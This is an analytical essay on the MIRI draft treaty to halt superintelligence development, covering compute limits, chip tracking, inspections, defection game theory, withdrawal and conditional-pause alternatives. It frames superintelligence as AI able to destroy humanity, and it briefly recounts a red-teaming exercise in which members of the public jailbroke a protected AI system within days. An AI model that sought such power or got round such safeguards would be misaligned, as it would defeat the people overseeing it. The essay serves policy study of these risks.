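In November 2025, Scher and colleagues, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a draft treaty that restricts AI training, chips and research together. A pause that covered AI models but let chips accumulate would become harder to maintain each month. The treaty's fifteen articles are meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it can be done safely, which the researchers think could take decades. For legal purposes, they define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because inspectors couldn't test for that, most of the articles limit things they can count.

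### Two governments with a veto

Any state could join the treaty, but the United States and China alone would form the first Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A technical body would track chips, review training and propose changes to the limits, and either government could veto its decisions. Other members could recommend amendments but not vote on them.

Scher and colleagues expect most other states to follow the two leading powers, partly because only members could buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Taiwan is a special case, since it makes most of the world's AI chips but its legal status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements for the AI treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but it accepts international inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

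The vetoes make the treaty easier for two rivals to sign, but they weaken it. If a member suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval. But approval requires consensus, so either power could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both powers all of the technical body's data and letting each gather its own intelligence. A refusal would also be a warning, although Iraq's obstruction of inspectors shows that a government may refuse for reasons other than hiding a violation.

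### The limits

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs (FLOP) and chips by comparison with Nvidia's H100. Scher and colleagues call all the numbers best guesses.

| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Training a new model** | Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| **Training a new model** | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
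| **Training a new model** | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned unless the technical body grants an exemption |
| **Further training of an older model** | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| **Keeping chips together or networked** | More than 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of an undeclared but legal cluster could therefore train small models, but training a banned one would be impractical.

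By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the upper limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times as much computing as the limit allows. People could go on using these models, since developers have released many of them for anyone to download. The limit on further training is meant to stop people from making them much more capable.

Members would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and bring it into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still rent them out or run existing AI services. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would give 14 days' notice before moving any.

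The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, to prevent a member from building up capacity for a breakout. In Gan's model, growth in compute eventually ends the pause. A cap would slow that growth, but the draft does not require one, and compute would keep growing if either government objected to a cap.

### Why a compute limit wears out

A cap on training compute becomes obsolete as researchers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. Emissions caps don't have this problem, because a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2040 will do roughly as much warming as one emitted today. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The table shows how this would affect the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

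| Years after signing | Compute needed to match a model at the original limit | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| **1** | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| **2** | 1.1 × 10²³ | 12 weeks |
| **4** | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |

The technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor home computers. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

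The draft therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also bans work on spreading training across many small sites and on more efficient AI chips, which would make a data centre easier to hide. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal. If these rules reduced the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the limit would erode as much in about eleven years as it otherwise would in four.

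A ban on research is much harder to check than a limit on chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred play a critical role. American and Chinese officials could interview them, follow their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. But the draft's commentary acknowledges that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different approach to AI without anyone noticing.

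Existing AI systems could also do the research. The draft puts lighter controls on running a finished model than on training one because, in August 2025, it was not clear that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can do a large share of AI research, a treaty will have to control their use as well, which would be more intrusive. Amodei says AI is already the main driver of faster progress, so a treaty signed now would probably need those controls from the start.

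### What inspectors could observe

Some of the tools needed to enforce the draft already exist, and others are still in development. The table draws on Scher and colleagues' November 2025 assessment.

| What to check | What inspectors could observe | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip production** | A few factories, their suppliers and their sales records | Feasible now, although China's own supply chain is growing |
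| **Location of data centres** | Buildings, heat and power use | Good for 100,000 chips and probably for 10,000; unclear for 1,000; difficult below 100 |
| **Use of declared chips** | Power use, network traffic, cameras and records of each task | Possible with inspectors on site, but methods are immature |
| **Chips that report on themselves** | Signed records of what each chip has done | Two to five years away for devices that could resist a state |

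Scholefield and colleagues rank the main methods in much the same order. They consider customs and financial intelligence the most feasible, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally devices in the chips.

The size of each site matters as much as the total number of missing chips. About a million chips may be unaccounted for worldwide. A government that hid that many in sites of 10,000 chips each would need 100 sites, and intelligence agencies could probably find most of them. With 1,000 chips per site, it would need 1,000 sites, and nobody knows how many of those would be found. Training a large model across so many sites is currently difficult, which is why the draft bans research that would make it easier.

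Inside a declared facility, inspectors would have to distinguish training from ordinary use. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model did. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow connections between chips, which would let a company serve its customers but not train a large model. They could also rerun some of the operator's declared tasks and check that the results matched. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

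These checks could expose secrets, because the developer would have to show inspectors all of its code and data for any training run between the two limits. The draft forbids inspectors to take away storage devices or data, but they could still remember an idea and pass it to a rival.

Chips that report their own activity could reduce the need for such visits. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes attaching a security processor to each AI chip to prove what the chip had done without revealing everything about the work. Rivals would have to trust the processor, so each side might build its own, and the chip would run only if both processors agreed.

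Inspectors would also take finished devices apart to look for tampering. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance if there were 100. This would be much more useful against a government that needed thousands of altered chips for a secret training run than against a thief, who might need only one to copy a powerful model.

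### Should chips enforce the rules themselves?

The security processors could go further and refuse to run forbidden training. All the main governments would have to sign any change to the rules, so no government could switch them off on its own. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that this could be less stable than an agreement in which inspectors report violations and governments respond, even though it looks safer.

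Suppose keeping the treaty is worth 1 to each of two rivals, winning a race is worth w, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let d be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p the chance that the first state to defect would win if the race did not end in catastrophe. The expected value of defecting is w(1 − d)p, and the treaty is stable if this is less than 1. If w is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, neither state defects unless it sees at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. Raising w to 2 lowers this threshold to 56 per cent.

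A treaty's designers can do little about how strongly a government wants to win, but they can affect p by limiting the first defector's head start. If governments rely on inspections, a state that discovers a breach can abandon the limits at once, which keeps p close to 50 per cent between equals. If the chips themselves enforce the limits, a state that secretly finds a way around them can race while its rival is still restricted, and the rival has to break the restrictions on its own chips before it can respond.

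The argument does not hold if a state could win, or cause a catastrophe, within hours of breaking the rules. Its rival would then have no time to respond, and automatic enforcement would be safer. According to the paper, this is implausible at present, but an agreement based on inspections could collapse very quickly because both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready to use.

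The numbers probably make the treaty look somewhat too stable because, as the paper acknowledges, most governments would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing to a rival is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the chance of winning needed to make defection worthwhile falls from 74 to 68 per cent.

The paper also misstates one of its results. It says a treaty is stable, however large the head start, if the risk of catastrophe is above 1/w, but its formula gives a threshold of 1 − 1/w. For a government that values victory at 4 (w = 4), the risk must therefore be above 75 per cent, not 25.

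### Violations and countries outside

A member accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand more monitoring, require the member to give up chips, or call for sanctions. If nothing else worked, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities. That member would have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was gone. The Council would review the action afterwards, though a Council member could veto any finding against itself.

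This resembles the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect between rivals, but with a clearer red line. A training run above 10²⁴ FLOP breaks the treaty unless the technical body has granted an exemption, and an unauthorised run is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence. Members also promise not to treat a justified and limited strike as an act of aggression, which might prevent some retaliation.

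Countries outside the treaty would face the same threat without having made that promise. To show that such actions are possible, Scher and colleagues cite the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. A strike on a nuclear-armed state would carry a much greater risk of war, so the threat is least believable against the countries most able to build superintelligence.

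Peaceful pressure would have some time to work first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both paused but no other country did, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. During that time, non-members could not buy chips from members, although they could still rent monitored computing power.

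### Leaving the treaty

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight treaty regimes covering nuclear, biological and naval weapons, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. None sets criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most let a member withdraw after giving notice, and several require it to cite extraordinary events. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

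The two proposals for AI differ on withdrawal. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice. During that time the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Finke recommends four months' notice and assumes that little besides reputation would hold members to the treaty.

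Finke bases the four-month notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members could free themselves from the limits before the outsider caught up. The notice period could be longer if members could reliably detect or prevent such a project.

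The stricter exit rule may encourage cheating. In Barrett's climate model, a punishment that deters exit also deters cheating. But under this rule, a state that wanted to enter an AI race would have to give up its chips if it left openly, and could keep them if it stayed and cheated. The rule therefore helps only if inspectors are good at finding cheats. If the treaty instead allowed states to leave at short notice and keep their chips, one power could announce its departure and the other could follow the same day. Neither would gain much of a head start unless it had prepared in secret.

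Scher and colleagues mention stronger ways to keep members in the treaty. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that could permanently disable the chips, or keep important equipment in third countries. Such arrangements would strongly discourage withdrawal, but they would also give each government a way to disable AI services that its rival's hospitals and banks might depend on.

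### Deciding when to relax the limits

The limits should eventually loosen if AI becomes safe enough. Finke grades possible conditions for raising a compute limit on four qualities and considers one of them the most important.

| Condition | Reflects the real risk | Easy to verify | Respects sovereignty | Has good precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None set in advance** | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
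| **A fixed date** | Low | High | Medium | High |
| **Extraordinary events** | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| **No AI-related incidents** | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| **A joint global AI project exists** | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| **Enough progress on safety and preparedness** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

Progress on safety is the condition closest to the treaty's purpose, but companies would try hard to appear to meet it. Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers to ten requests, and nobody succeeded with all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded with all ten within five days. Governments that had relaxed a treaty after the first test would have acted too early.

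Nobody yet knows how to write a good condition, so Finke proposes imposing the limits first and having a new organisation draft the conditions over the next five years. If members could not agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

Finke's plan gives most of the bargaining power to the member that least wants the limits, because that member can refuse every proposal and wait. Each government would also have more reason to prepare for a race as the fifth year approached. The draft by Scher and colleagues instead lets the more cautious government keep the limits in place, because the treaty has no end date and both powers must agree before any limit can be relaxed for good.

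### A treaty that waits for evidence of danger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let development continue until testing revealed a serious danger. Government AI safety institutes would test each model above a compute threshold at intervals during its development. If they found an unacceptable risk of misuse or loss of control, members would have to ensure that work on the model paused. The institutes would set the compute threshold. Other proposals suggest thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

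A conditional treaty may be easier to sign because governments do not have to agree on the risk in advance. Suppose two governments would each lose 10 from a halt. One thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the audits will lead to a halt, so its expected loss from the treaty is 0.5. The other puts the chance at 60 per cent and expects to get the halt it wants. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the sceptical government would lose the full 10 from the start.

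However, both governments would have to trust the audits, and the science behind them is still immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's warning that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also note that an institute may be able to examine in depth only models developed in its own country. Washington would then depend on a Chinese institute to stop China's best model, and vice versa. Each institute would be under pressure to find reasons to let its own country's development continue.

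A conditional pause would also begin later, when the models in use were more capable and AI was closer to superintelligence. The threshold experiments suggest that a fixed number works better than a danger point that players have to guess. A conditional treaty could still be a useful first step if it got inspectors into data centres before a halt became necessary, but it would be a poor substitute for a limit if a single training run could take AI from acceptable to uncontrollable.

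### Objections and replies

Critics of arms control for AI often argue that software is too easy to hide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, lists this among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Supporters reply that a cheat would have to evade several kinds of detection at once. If satellites, sales records and whistleblowers each had an independent 30 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, the chance that at least one would succeed is 66 per cent, twice the chance that deters cheating in Gan's main example. But the chances may not be independent, since putting a project inside a military base makes all three less likely to succeed. The reply is strongest for large training runs and weakest for small research teams.

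The treaty would also concentrate power. Two governments would control a vital technology, watch its researchers and change the rules for everyone else. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because the first aligned superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is far off, the treaty would create these dangers now to prevent something that might not happen for decades. Giving other members a vote on amendments could partly address the objection, although it would make agreement slower.

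Medicine and industry would lose the benefits that better general-purpose models might have brought. The draft would reduce this loss by allowing existing models and exempting safe uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. How much the loss matters depends on how far ahead a government looks. Suppose a ten-year halt would cut the chance of human extinction from 10 to 5 per cent. For a government that cares about the whole future, the halt is worthwhile if the delay reduces that future's value by less than about 5 per cent. A government that mainly cares about the next ten years would give up most of the benefits it hoped for.

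Rivals may also see the treaty as a trick to preserve someone else's lead. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to secure American dominance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. But China could reasonably think the treaty would preserve that lead, since American companies could keep using their best models while Chinese companies could not train new ones to match them. Sharing access to existing models might help, but it would make the treaty less attractive to the United States.

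Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an understanding of what would make it stable. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, and outline gradual steps towards it. The United States and China would first declare some of their chips and research. They would then open secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports each year and give notice of major training runs, and would negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 would cover part of the second stage, but neither has yet agreed to tell the other where its chips are.
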